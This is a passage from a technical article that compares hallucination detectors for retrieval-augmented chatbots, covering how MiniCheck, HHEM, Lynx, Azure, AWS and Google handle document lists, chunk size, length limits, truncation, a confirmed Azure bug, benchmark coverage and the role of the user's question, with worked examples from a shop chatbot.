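Training data may be one reason for a smaller setting. The synthetic documents in the original *MiniCheck* data are all shorter than 500 words, and Bespoke Labs followed the same scheme to make its own. If those are about as short, a 10,000-word context would be far longer than the synthetic examples used to fine-tune its model.

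#### Parallel lists

MiniCheck's software takes two lists, `docs` and `claims`, and matches them item by item. It checks the first claim against only the first document, the second claim against only the second document, and so on. The example from Bespoke Labs checks two claims against one document, so it lists that document twice: `docs=[doc, doc], claims=[claim_1, claim_2]`.

Suppose the shop's developer wants to check a two-sentence answer, where s1 is about the return window and s2 is about the refund time. The search step has found one passage about returns and one about refunds.

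| `docs` | `claims` | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| [returns, refunds] | [s1, s2] | each sentence with the right passage, by luck |
| [refunds, returns] | [s1, s2] | each sentence with the wrong passage |
| [returns, refunds, returns, refunds] | [s1, s1, s2, s2] | each sentence with each passage (separate reading) |
| [returns + refunds, returns + refunds] | [s1, s2] | each sentence with both passages (joint reading) |

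The first two calls differ only in the order of the search results, but the second will probably flag both sentences even if the passages fully support them. The lists have equal lengths, so the input looks valid. The developer might notice only that MiniCheck seems to flag many good answers.

The third call is correct, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Tang and colleagues give the example of short biographies with 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. The Bespoke Labs software can avoid some of this work by reusing its processing of a document across claims.

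Other versions of MiniCheck have different interfaces. The one distributed by Ollama, a tool for running models on a personal computer, has one field for a document and one for a claim, so there are no lists to misread. A wrapper for the Guardrails library, described in the documentation for Bespoke Labs' model, accepts a list of contexts and can also split the response into sentences. A benchmark report should therefore name the software used as well as the model.

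### Services that accept a list

Google's service accepts up to 200 facts. Google Cloud advises developers not to put everything into one very large fact, because smaller facts give better results. Each fact can also have attributes, such as an author or a title.

Google's service counts the attributes as evidence. In its example, the text is "Toronto is the capital of Ontario" and the author is Wikipedia. The service treats "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" as grounded, but gives less support to a version that cites the Government of Ontario instead. A developer who moves the same data to HHEM has to copy the author into the premise, or the claim about Wikipedia loses its support.

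Google's service also returns citations that link each sentence of the response to supporting passages. These can help a developer find the relevant text, but one in Google's documentation looks wrong. The response correctly states that the film *Titanic* came out in 1997, and it gets a support score of 0.99. However, the citation for that sentence leads to a passage about the ship's sinking in 1912. The 1997 release date appears only in the other passage.

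It is less clear whether Google's service can combine two facts to support one claim. Google Cloud says a claim needs support from "one or more" facts, which seems to allow combining them but would also fit a service that checks the facts one by one. The two pages about the Barista 200 would make a good test. If the service passes the answer with both pages but fails it with each page alone, it can combine evidence.

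AWS states that if a request contains several grounding sources, it combines them and evaluates them together. Its check would therefore have all the evidence about the Barista 200 in one place. But the developer gets a single grounding score for the combined text, and that score doesn't identify which source supports the response or reveal a conflict between two sources.

Azure's `groundingSources` field takes an array of texts, but Microsoft's reference page doesn't explain how the service combines them. The size limit applies to all the sources in a request together, perhaps because the service joins them, or perhaps just to cap the amount of work. Developers would need to test whether it joins them.

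### Chunk size

Splitting the context into pieces and keeping the best score is a older practice than RAG detectors. SummaC, published by Laban and colleagues in 2022, checks summaries against their source documents. Its simpler version divides the document into sentences or paragraphs, finds the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, and averages these scores. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained network that uses all the scores. AlignScore, from 2023, keeps the maximum but uses longer chunks of about 350 tokens.

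Longer chunks are less likely to separate two pieces of evidence. When Tang and colleagues tested SummaC on their benchmark, they changed its default chunk from a single sentence to a paragraph, because most of their examples required several sentences of evidence. They report that the change improved SummaC's overall performance and speed. Because the inference model stayed the same, this test shows the effect of chunk size more clearly than a comparison of SummaC with MiniCheck, which also differ in their models and training data.

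The longest possible chunk isn't necessarily best. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.1-Open with the company's newer commercial model, HHEM-2.3, on short and long premises. The examples come from TofuEval, a set of summaries of media interviews (MediaSum) and city council meetings (MeetingBank). Vectara divided each dataset into short and long premises at 4,608 characters and used a threshold of 0.5.

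| Dataset and premise length | HHEM-2.1-Open balanced accuracy | HHEM-2.1-Open recall | HHEM-2.3 balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSum, shorter | 71.6% | 0.53 | 78.5% |
| MediaSum, longer | 62.6% | 0.33 | 78.2% |
| MeetingBank, shorter | 63.4% | 0.35 | 77.9% |
| MeetingBank, longer | 78.6% | 0.67 | 86.0% |

The open model did worse on long interviews but much better on long meetings. It passed between 90% and 92% of supported responses in all four groups, as calculated from its balanced accuracy and recall, so nearly all the change came from how many hallucinations it caught.

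Length alone can't explain both results. The short and long groups contain different documents and summaries, so the hallucinations in the long meetings may have been easier to find. A better experiment would keep the response and its evidence the same and add text around the evidence.

Vectara's other results fit the idea that HHEM-2.1-Open has trouble with long premises. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, its recall fell as premises got longer, while HHEM-2.3's rose. When premises exceeded 1,536 characters, the open model's scores for hallucinated responses were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so they did little to identify hallucinations. Vectara attributes the weakness to the mostly short texts used to train T5, the model on which HHEM-2.1-Open is based. Vectara sells HHEM-2.3 and so benefits from the comparison, but it also made HHEM-2.1-Open.

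These results suggest that the right chunk size depends on the detector. Splitting the context into several shorter premises might improve results with HHEM-2.1-Open, though it could separate related evidence. It would probably help less with HHEM-2.3.

### Irrelevant passages, order and spread-out evidence

Search results often include passages irrelevant to the answer. Under separate reading, adding such a passage can raise the maximum score but never lower it, so it can't cause a false alarm, though it can cause a hallucination to pass. Under joint reading, the extra text might lower the score by making the detector less sensitive to the evidence, or raise it by including a phrase that makes an unsupported claim look supported.

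Document order does not affect separate reading, because the maximum is the same in any order. It can affect joint reading, since a language model's output depends on where each word appears. Order matters even more if the software joins the documents and then cuts the result into chunks. If the two pages about the Barista 200 are adjacent, they may fall in the same chunk, and the answer passes, but if three long pages separate them, they fall in different chunks, and the detector flags it.

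A developer can test for this without labelled data by shuffling the passages and scoring the response again. The order of search results rarely affects whether they support an answer, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the two is probably wrong.

Evidence spread over several documents is harder to study with existing benchmarks. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets don't require a detector to combine evidence from different documents or from distant parts of one document. They found no need to append documents, but separate reading was unlikely to fail on this data, so the finding doesn't show that separate reading is safe for a shop whose product classes and return periods are on different pages.

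One of their ten datasets, ExpertQA, does include answers that annotators checked against several documents joined together. MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4 both had their lowest scores on it, about 59% balanced accuracy. Chunking is unlikely to be the main reason, because the joined documents average only about 500 words and many would fit into a single MiniCheck-FT5 chunk. The other detectors also scored 60% or less, which suggests that the examples or their labels are difficult for some other reason.

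If the extra calls are acceptable, a developer could run the detector both ways and examine the responses on which the results differ. If a response passes only when the documents are read together, its evidence may be split between them, as with the Barista 200. If it passes only when they are read separately, two documents may conflict, or the longer text may have caused a detector error. A person would have to read the passages to find the cause, but only for these responses.

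## Length limits and examples that cannot be scored

Joining the retrieved passages gives a detector all the evidence at once, but the joined text may be longer than the detector accepts. Detector makers set these limits in different units.

| Detector | Context | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 55,000 characters for all sources together | 7,500 characters | 7,500 characters |
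| AWS | 100,000 characters | 1,000 characters | 5,000 characters |
| Google Cloud | 200 facts of up to 10,000 characters each | no field | 4,096 tokens |
| Bespoke Labs MiniCheck | splits long documents into chunks of up to 32,000 tokens by default | no field | one sentence per claim |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | "unlimited" | no field | "unlimited" |
| Vectara HHEM-1.0 | 512 tokens, shared with the response | no field | shares the 512 tokens |

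Azure's limits are the least certain. Microsoft's *Quickstart* gives the 7,500-character limits, and Microsoft's technical reference gives the 55,000-character total for the sources. The newest version of the overview has no figures, only a statement that the maximum "varies by mode". One mode returns a quick verdict, and the other also explains the verdict.

Azure accepts roughly 9,000 words of context and AWS roughly 17,000, assuming about six characters per English word, including the space. Google accepts 200 facts of up to 10,000 characters each, or two million characters in total, so a developer would have to split a 12,000-character help page into two facts. Splitting doesn't help with Azure, because its limit applies to the total length of the context.

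Fields other than the context can also be too long. If a customer pastes a 1,200-character order confirmation into the chat, the question is too long for AWS even when the help page and the answer are short.

Detectors also count tokens differently. Google Cloud counts each word and each period as one token. HHEM's tokens are the word pieces that a language model takes as input, so 512 of them cover only about 380 English words.

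Vectara calls the context length of HHEM-2.1-Open unlimited, but longer inputs take more time and memory. The model takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens on a modern desktop processor.

### Errors, truncation and wrong verdicts

When an input is too long, a detector may return an error, silently cut the text, or return a wrong verdict. An error is the easiest to handle because the developer knows there is no verdict and can shorten the input or send the response to a person. Microsoft states that Azure returns an error when the text or the sources exceed the limit.

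Silent truncation means the software drops the excess text without warning and scores the rest. If the dropped text contained the evidence for a response, the detector will flag the response even though the full context supports it. The detector also can't find hallucinations at the end of a response if that part was dropped.

A developer can mistakenly turn on truncation for HHEM-2.1-Open. With long inputs, the Transformers library may warn that the text exceeds the model's maximum length. Vectara tells developers to ignore this warning, which comes from the older model that HHEM is built on. If a cautious developer turns on truncation instead, the library cuts the text at 512 tokens, by default from the end, where HHEM's template puts the hypothesis (the response being checked). With a long enough premise, HHEM would return a score even though none of the response was left in its input.

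AWS and Google Cloud publish their length limits but don't explain what happens when an input exceeds them. A developer can check for truncation by adding an obviously unsupported sentence to the end of a short response and a very long one. If the detector flags the sentence only in the short response, it may be dropping the end of the long one. To test the context, the developer can put the only passage that supports an answer at the end of a short context and a very long one. If the detector flags the answer only with the long context, it may be dropping the end of that context.

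### Azure's 750-character bug

A detector can also fail on inputs well within its documented limit. *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025), a developer's March post on Microsoft's support forum, reports three results from Azure.

| Length of the submitted text | Azure's result |
|---|---|
| 750 characters | true |
| 751 characters | false |
| 7,501 characters | length error |

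Azure returns "true" when it finds ungrounded text, so one extra character changed the result from flagged to passed. J C reported the same failure for any text over 750 characters, a tenth of the documented limit.

On April 4, 2025, a Microsoft moderator replied that the company had confirmed the bug but had no estimated date for a fix. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a fix since. Anyone who relies on Azure should repeat the test with an ungrounded response slightly longer than 750 characters.

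The shop's answer about the coffee machine is about 160 characters long, so the bug would not affect it. An answer five times as long would pass regardless of its content. The developer would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the request succeeds and "false" is the normal result for a good answer.

On a benchmark, the bug would reduce Azure's recall on long responses to zero, but no results would be missing. If half of those responses were hallucinated, Azure's accuracy on them would be 0.5.

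Emery and colleagues report a score of exactly 0.500 for Azure on HalluMix's summaries of government reports. Many of these summaries are probably far longer than 750 characters. The hallucinated examples there are summaries of unrelated documents, which should be easy to catch. The bug would explain the score, but so would Azure flagging every summary. Azure's recall on these summaries alone would distinguish the two explanations.

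### HHEM-1.0 and HHEM-2.1-Open

Vectara replaced HHEM-1.0 with a model that has no fixed limit on input length, and argues that the longer context makes detection more accurate for RAG. Its results on the question-answering part of RAGTruth seem to support this.

| | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 52.6% | 74.3% |
| Hallucinated responses flagged | 26 of 160 | 87 of 160 |
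| Supported responses wrongly flagged | 82 of 740 | 43 of 740 |

Vectara publishes only percentages, so the counts here are based on the assumption that it used the 900 responses HaluBench took from RAGTruth, 160 of which are hallucinated. The balanced accuracy, recall and precision calculated from these counts match all of Vectara's figures.

The cap can't fully explain HHEM-1.0's poor result. The detector mainly failed by passing 134 of the 160 hallucinated responses, but losing part of the context should usually make a detector find less support and flag more responses. Truncation could explain the missed hallucinations if it removed part of the response, but Vectara doesn't explain how HHEM-1.0 handled text above the cap.

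Many of the premises were probably short enough for HHEM-1.0. In a later test on a larger selection from the same dataset, Vectara had at least 1,000 examples with premises under 1,024 characters, or about 250 tokens.

HHEM-1.0 also made mistakes on very short texts. The *Boyhood* summary with the unsupported names and its source together are far below 512 tokens, but HHEM-1.0 passed the summary. The commercial HHEM-2.1 did not, so the newer generation had improved in ways unrelated to length.

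Vectara reports that the newer model, HHEM-2.1-Open, did worse than HHEM-1.0 on AggreFact-SOTA, a set of summaries written by older language models. Its balanced accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 78.9% for HHEM-1.0. Removing the length cap should not have lowered accuracy by itself, so the models probably differ in other ways too.

A fairer test of the cap would run HHEM-2.1-Open twice on the same examples, once with the full premise and once with the premise cut so that the whole input fits in 512 tokens. The difference between the two results would measure the effect of the cap alone.

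### Why missing examples can flatter a detector

When a detector returns an error on a test example, researchers often omit that example from the detector's results. *Coverage* is the share of test examples for which a detector returned a usable verdict. A detector with low coverage can look better than it is if the omitted examples are harder than the rest.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 short examples and 20 long ones. Two detectors are equally good, with 85% accuracy on short examples and 60% on long ones, but one of them can't accept long inputs.

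| | Short examples | Long examples | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all inputs | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Accepts short inputs only | 68 of 80 | no verdict | 68 of 80 = 85% |

The more limited detector scores higher because its score covers only the short examples, which are easier. It would still score higher if its accuracy on those examples were only 82%.

The accuracy on the full set is unknown, but it has a minimum and a maximum. If c is the coverage and a is the accuracy on the scored examples, then:

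- Lowest possible accuracy: c × a
- Highest possible accuracy: c × a + (1 − c)

The minimum is the score the detector would have if it got every missing example wrong, and the maximum is the score if it got them all right. The gap between them is always 1 − c, the share of missing examples.

#### Azure in HalluMix

Emery and colleagues could not get Azure verdicts for 304 of the roughly 6,500 examples in HalluMix, all among those with the longest contexts, so Azure's coverage was about 95.3%. Its accuracy on the rest was 0.784, fifth of seven detectors. Emery and colleagues warn that this figure may be too high because long examples are generally harder.

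| Azure's verdicts on the 304 missing examples | Accuracy on the full set | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| all wrong | 0.747 | sixth |
| half right | 0.771 | fifth |
| as accurate as on the rest | 0.784 | fifth |
| all right | 0.794 | fourth |

The missing examples could therefore change Azure's rank, but it would most likely stay fifth. Azure would need to get about 85% of them right to overtake Ragas, which scored 0.787, and it did worse than that on the shorter examples. It would fall behind HHEM, which scored 0.749, only if it got nearly all of the missing examples wrong.

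The missing examples may also include more supported responses than hallucinated ones. To imitate a noisy search, Emery and colleagues added ten irrelevant passages to each supported example but none to the hallucinated examples. This made the supported examples longer and so more likely to exceed Azure's limit. Leaving out supported examples gives Azure fewer chances to wrongly flag one, which could inflate its precision of 0.781, the highest of the seven.

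Long examples aren't always harder for detectors. Lynx was more than 90% accurate on HalluMix's summaries of government reports and scientific papers, so dropping the longest examples could lower its score. The bounds hold either way because they don't depend on how hard the missing examples are.

#### Azure in PlaceboBench

The problem is much larger in PlaceboBench, a set of 483 answers to medical questions. Blue Guardrails, which sells its own detector, tests seven tools on this data in *Hallucination Detection Comparison*. For Azure's tool, it had to exclude every example with a context longer than 55,000 characters, which left 294. The other six tools ran on the full set.

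Azure's coverage was therefore 60.9%, so its lowest and highest possible accuracies differ by 39 percentage points. The tools other than the company's own product had accuracies between 53.6% and 62.3%. If Azure's accuracy on its 294 examples was at the bottom of that range, its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 33% to 72%, so it could rank first or last among those six tools.

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by comparing all the tools on the 294 examples that Azure accepted. This would be fair, but it would leave out the long contexts, and a hospital or shop with long documents needs to know how a detector handles those.

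Anyone who uses a detector also needs a rule for responses it can't score. A benchmark can count each missing verdict as a flag if the shop blocks those responses, or as a pass if the shop sends them to the customer. Either rule gives a single accuracy for the full set instead of a range, but that figure measures the detector and the shop's rule together.

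## When the detector needs the question

Even when an input fits within every length limit, a detector may be unable to judge the response without the question, because some responses mean little on their own. Microsoft's *Quickstart* for Azure includes an example. The source is a post by a 21-year-old who works at a bank for "10/hour" and is thinking of moving to Chase, another bank. The question asks for her current hourly pay, and Azure flags the response "12/hour".

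On its own, "12/hour" is not a statement, so it can't be true or false. A detector could still catch this error without the question, because the figure isn't in the post. A harder test could use numbers that are in the post, which mentions that the writer gets 40 hours a week in her current job and that Chase could offer her only 20.

| Question | Response | Appears in the post | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
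| How much does she earn per hour? | 12/hour | no | no |
| How many hours a week does she get now? | 20 hours/week | yes | no |
| How many hours a week could Chase offer her? | 20 hours/week | yes | yes |

The last two rows have the same context and response, but their correct verdicts are opposite. A detector with no question field receives identical inputs in both cases, so it will normally return the same verdict for both and get one wrong.

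HaluBench's question about the longest field goal works the same way. The response is the single word "Rams", which occurs several times in the passage. Other answers in the benchmark include "3.7%" and "rRT-PCR test". But one hallucinated answer reads, "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York." A detector can check that sentence without the question because it names both buildings and the city.

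### Reading the response as a full statement

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines what it means for a source to support a response. The definition starts from the *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when someone said it. An example is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because the reader doesn't know who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify the point in his life it refers to.

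Many responses make sense only within their conversation, so the definition replaces each one with its *explicature*, a standalone paraphrase with the same meaning. If a user asks how old Harrison was when the album came out and the system answers "25 years old", the explicature is a full sentence saying that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The source supports the response if a typical listener would agree that, according to the source, the explicature is true.

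This test separates the two identical answers about working hours. The statement "According to the post, Chase could offer the writer 20 hours a week" is true, but "According to the post, she gets 20 hours a week now" is not.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators work in two stages. The annotators first saw the conversation without the source and decided whether they could interpret the response. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported the response. The researchers found it crucial to hide the source at first, because annotators who can see it may fill in missing meaning themselves. A detector could make a similar mistake. Given only the answer "Rams" and a report of a football game, it might interpret the answer as a statement the report supports, such as that the Rams played, and pass the answer.

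The latest question is not always enough either. In the Harrison example, the user asks for Harrison's first solo album, then asks, "how old was he when it was released?" "He" and "it" are unclear without the earlier exchange. The shop's customer might follow the coffee machine question with "And a toaster?" and get the answer "No". If a detector accepts only one question, the developer has to expand the follow-up to "Can I return a toaster if I've opened the box?"

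*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) applied this framework to short answers. It points out that the question "when did the first dinosaurs live" and the answer "230 million years ago" together amount to the statement "the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago". The paper's automatic check gave an entailment model both the question and the answer and tested whether a passage supported them. Across the systems they studied, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings, but for individual answers the correlation was much lower and less consistent. The check was therefore good enough to rank systems, but a shop that blocks single responses needs a detector that is reliable on each one.

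### Converting the question and answer into a sentence

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used a three-step method that has a language model write out the full statement before checking it.

1. One model combines the question and the answer into a declarative sentence, which becomes the hypothesis.
2. A second model finds the sentence in the document that contains the answer and rewrites it to make sense alone, for example by changing "The series" to "The series The Good Place". This becomes the premise.
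3. An entailment model decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis.

In one example, the question is who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, and the answer is Ted Danson. The hypothesis becomes "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." The premise says that Danson plays a character named Michael but not that Michael is the bad guy, so the entailment model rejects the answer as ungrounded, even though it is correct.

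The researchers tested the method on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The entailment model, trained only on general inference examples, rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable questions, for a balanced accuracy of 80.5%.

In another test, a question-answering system answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about. Its F1 rose from 81.6 to 87.1 when its own confidence was combined with the score of an entailment model trained partly on converted questions. This F1 measures how closely the answers match reference answers, not how well a detector finds hallucinations.

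Rewriting the question and answer as a sentence also helped. When Chen, Choi and Durrett just joined the two together, the entailment model did worse on every dataset.

Conversion can also hide an error. In one case, the question was "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the system wrongly answered "Mike Pence". The converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States." This was true at the time, so a document could easily support it, and the wrong answer would pass. Only seven of the 300 verification errors the researchers examined came from question conversion, though five of those seven let a wrong answer through.

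Later methods rewrite responses in other ways. *RARR* (2022) gives the question to a model that makes each sentence of a longer answer standalone, then discards any rewrite whose length changes by more than four tokens. This limit restricts what the model can add, but it would also rule out expanding "Rams" into a full sentence about the longest field goal. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) uses fixed templates when only a few answers are possible. For medical trials, "no significant difference" becomes a sentence that names the treatment, the comparison treatment and the outcome. Templates avoid the Mike Pence error, but nobody could write them for every question a shop's customers might ask. The detector in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also rewrites the response, turning it into self-contained claims as its first step.

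### Lynx

Ravi and colleagues define faithfulness in relation to the question, so Lynx's prompt includes the question as well as the document and the answer, each in a labelled field after the instructions. The question's label includes the words "THIS DOES NOT COUNT AS BACKGROUND INFORMATION", so Lynx should use the question to interpret the answer, but not as evidence for it. For "Rams", it should work out that the answer means the Rams kicked the longest field goal, compare the two distances in the document and return FAIL. Lynx outputs its reasoning as bullet points, followed by the score.

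The researchers built Lynx in four steps.

1. They took 600 examples from each of four datasets (RAGTruth, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA), for a total of 2,400. Another 800 examples served for validation.
2. For half of the 2,400, GPT-4o altered the correct answer so that it still looked valid but conflicted with the document.
3. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for each example. For an altered answer, its prompt included the original answer and the change, and told it to explain the fault without referring to either by name. For an unaltered answer, the prompt told it to explain why the answer was faithful.
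4. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to produce the reasoning and the score from the question, document and answer alone.

GPT-4o was given each verdict and only had to write reasoning to justify it, while Lynx has to find the error itself. Lynx can become a better detector than GPT-4o because the labels don't depend on GPT-4o's ability to spot hallucinations.

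#### Results on HaluBench

Each HaluBench example has a question, a context, an answer and a label. Of the roughly 15,000 examples, 10,000 come from an earlier dataset called HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth, and 1,000 each from DROP, CovidQA, PubMedQA and FinanceBench. The accuracies below are from 2024, and the models are now old.

| Model | RAGTruth | PubMedQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx 70B | 80.2% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
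| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 82.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, without Lynx's training | 83.8% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Lynx 8B | 80.0% | 85.2% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, without Lynx's training | 80.0% | 70.7% | 70.4% |

The overall figures for these five models are unweighted averages of their accuracies on the six datasets, so HaluEval counts the same as RAGTruth. On average, the larger Lynx beat GPT-4o by less than one percentage point. It led by 8.3 points on PubMedQA, but that dataset also supplied some of Lynx's training examples, and GPT-4o altered the answers in both the training and test sets using the same method.

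On RAGTruth, the training lowered the larger model's accuracy from 83.8% to 80.2%, below the 82% that a detector would get by passing every response. This result contradicts the paper's claim that Lynx 70B is the most accurate model on every task. Training on correct answers that were deliberately altered may not have prepared Lynx for RAGTruth's hallucinations, which are mistakes that language models made while answering. When the researchers added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, accuracy on that dataset rose to 85.8%.

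The labels may also be less reliable than they seem. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of the labels in a sample of 200, but the sample came only from the four datasets with altered answers. The other two, HaluEval and RAGTruth, make up nearly three-quarters of the benchmark, and Sardana left them out of *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* after finding widespread annotation errors.

The HaluBench results don't show how much Lynx depends on the question. Every model that received the Lynx prompt got the question, and Ravi and colleagues report no test without it. Rerunning Lynx on the same examples without the question would be a simple way to find out.

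### Azure's task setting

Azure has a `query` field for the question, but a second field, `task`, seems to control whether the service uses it. The task can be `QnA` or `Summarization` (the default). According to the *Quickstart*, the object that contains the query holds data "when the task type is QnA". Microsoft's documentation for an earlier private preview states more clearly that this object "is only used when the task type is QnA".

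A developer who fills in the question but forgets to change the task will therefore probably get a verdict that ignores the question. Microsoft's documentation mentions no error or warning for this case. The mistake is also easy to make in LangChain, a library for building applications with language models, because its component for Azure's groundedness check also defaults to `Summarization`.

Choosing the wrong task in Azure could change the verdict on full sentences that need no question, as well as on short answers. Microsoft writes in its newest overview that the choice of task "adjusts detection sensitivity".

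A developer could test this with the post about the bank job by submitting "20 hours/week" once with the question about the current job and once with the question about Chase. With the task set to `QnA`, Azure should flag the first and pass the second. If the verdicts differ under `QnA` but are identical under `Summarization`, Azure is probably ignoring the query under `Summarization`. Several such pairs would be better than one, since Azure could also get a pair wrong for other reasons.

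Even with the right task, it is unclear how much Azure relies on the question. In the *Quickstart*, Azure flags "12/hour", explaining that the post mentions "10/hour" but not "12/hour", and labels the answer "neutral". But combined with the question, the answer means that she earns 12 an hour at the bank, which contradicts the post. Azure is right to flag the answer, but it could have produced the same explanation without the question.

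### Four ways to handle a mismatch

Sometimes developers and researchers have a question but the detector has no field for it, as with HHEM and MiniCheck. In other cases, the detector needs a question but the data has none. The "Rams" example here illustrates four common ways to deal with such mismatches.

| Method | What the detector receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the question out | the passage and "Rams" | there is no statement to check |
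| Enter "None" as the question | the passage, "None" and "Rams" | the detector may treat "None" as a real question |
| Add the question to the context | the passage followed by the question, and "Rams" | the question may count as evidence |
| Rewrite the response | the passage and "The Rams kicked the longest field goal of the game" | the rewrite may change the claim |

Leaving out the question does little harm when the response is a full sentence. The shop's first answer begins, "Yes, you can return an opened coffee machine within 30 days of delivery", and everything after "Yes" makes sense without the question. If the chatbot had answered only "Yes", the detector would have no claim to compare with the passages. It might flag the answer because the passages don't entail the word "Yes" by itself, or pass it because nothing in them contradicts it. A detector without a question field could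 score badly on a benchmark with many short answers even if it checks full statements very well.

In HalluMix, Emery and colleagues entered "None" as the question when they ran Lynx. Lynx was trained on question-and-answer examples, so this input differs from its training data, though the effect on its accuracy is uncertain.

Rewriting the response makes its claim explicit but can also change it. A rewriter could turn a wrong answer into a true but unrelated statement, as in the Mike Pence example. If the rewriter is a language model that knows the right answer, it might also correct the response unnoticed. The detector would then check the corrected version, while the shop's customer would see the original error. A developer can reduce this risk by hiding the retrieved passages from the rewriter and keeping the original response for comparison.

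Rewriting also lets the detector check the question's assumptions, because it puts them into the claim. For example, SQuAD 2.0 includes the unanswerable question "What naval base fell to the Normans?" The passage describes a naval base named Dyrrachium that fell to the Byzantines. Rewriting turns the answer "Dyrrachium" into "The naval base Dyrrachium fell to the Normans." The premise doesn't mention the Normans, and the entailment model that Chen, Choi and Durrett tested correctly rejected the answer.

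### Adding the question to HHEM's premise

Sardana took the third approach for HHEM, placing the question after the context in the premise and leaving the response as the hypothesis. Sardana reports that this "improved HHEM results" over using the context alone, but gives no figures.

The finding is plausible. Several of the datasets contain short answers, and HHEM can't evaluate an answer like "Rams" unless its input includes the question. Sardana's labels also record whether an answer is correct, so a detector scores better if it flags answers that don't fit the question.

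Adding the question to the premise may cause HHEM to miss a hallucination, because HHEM checks the answer against the premise and the question is not evidence. Suppose a customer asks, "How do I get my free return shipping?" The shop's passages don't mention shipping costs, so the customer may be mistaken. The chatbot accepts the assumption and answers, "Return shipping is free. Contact us for a label." HHEM should flag this answer if the premise contains only the passages. But if the premise also includes the customer's words "free return shipping", HHEM might count those words as support for the answer.

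This is an argument, not an experimental result. HHEM may have learned to give questions little weight, since they don't assert anything. But its template puts the whole premise in one field, with no label like Lynx's to separate the question from the evidence. Sardana does not report results for questions with false assumptions, so performance on those questions could have fallen despite the overall improvement.

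A developer could test this by scoring "Return shipping is free" with three premises:

- the passages alone
- the passages and a neutral question, "Who pays for return shipping?"
- the passages and the loaded question, "How do I get my free return shipping?"

The neutral question shows the effect of adding a question on the same topic. If the loaded question raises the score much more than the neutral one does, HHEM is probably treating its assumption as evidence. The test would need many such questions because the exact wording could also affect the score.

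Lynx's label should prevent this error, but it may not always do so. Lynx's training examples come largely from datasets whose questions have answers in the text, so they probably include few questions with false assumptions. The same test would work for Lynx, with the question in its own field each time.

#### When the question contains facts

Sometimes the question provides information that the answer needs. Suppose a customer writes, "My coffee machine arrived on May 3. What's the last day I can return it?" The shop allows returns for 30 days from delivery, so the chatbot correctly answers "June 2". The passages contain the 30-day rule but not the delivery date. A detector that followed Lynx's instruction strictly could flag this answer, because the delivery date comes from the question, which "does not count".

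Adding the question to the premise solves this problem, but it also adds any false assumptions the question contains, like the one about free shipping. A better solution is to rewrite the answer as a conditional: "If the machine arrived on May 3, the last day to return it is June 2." The passages support this sentence without the question. The rewriter has to separate what customers say about their own situation, which can become a condition, from what they assume about the shop's policies, which the detector should check.

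### Evidence that the question can hurt

Including the question can also cause errors in detectors that accept it as input. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, gave GPT-3.5 claims and evidence from seven datasets and asked whether the evidence supported each claim. Adding the question to the input did not improve its average score. In some cases, GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected a claim that the evidence supported because the claim didn't quite answer the question.

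Adding the full response that the claim came from didn't help either, even though human annotators may have had access to it. Li and colleagues therefore left both the question and the response out of their main experiments.

This result is consistent with the earlier evidence from Chen, Choi and Durrett. Li and colleagues' printed examples of claims are full sentences, such as "Kellie Pickler won season 16 of Dancing with the Stars", so the question could add little to them. Chen, Choi and Durrett worked with names and short phrases, which need the question. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, which may be better at distinguishing groundedness from usefulness.

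A more recent detector, *KG-Guard* (2026), gained only slightly from the question. Removing the question text lowered its F1 by an average of 1.1 percentage points, while removing its other input, a graph of linked facts, lowered F1 by 6.0 points. Because *KG-Guard* uses this graph instead of retrieved passages, the figures may not carry over to the detectors a shop would use.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few responses. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are fragments such as "Yes" or "14 days", a detector that misjudges all of them without the question loses at most five points of accuracy. Researchers who test the effect of the question should therefore report results for fragments and full sentences separately.

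## Checking the response whole, by sentence or by claim

Detectors also differ in how much of the response they judge at once. HHEM and Lynx judge the whole response, while MiniCheck judges one sentence at a time. Ragas uses a language model to turn the response into short claims, then judges each claim. Span detectors, such as LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025), mark the exact words that lack support.

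| Unit | What the response field needs | What comes back | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | the full text | one score or verdict | HHEM, Lynx |
| Sentence | sentences that make sense alone, unless the detector also sees the rest | a verdict for each sentence | MiniCheck, Google |
| Extracted claim | the full text, usually with the question | a verdict for each claim | Ragas |
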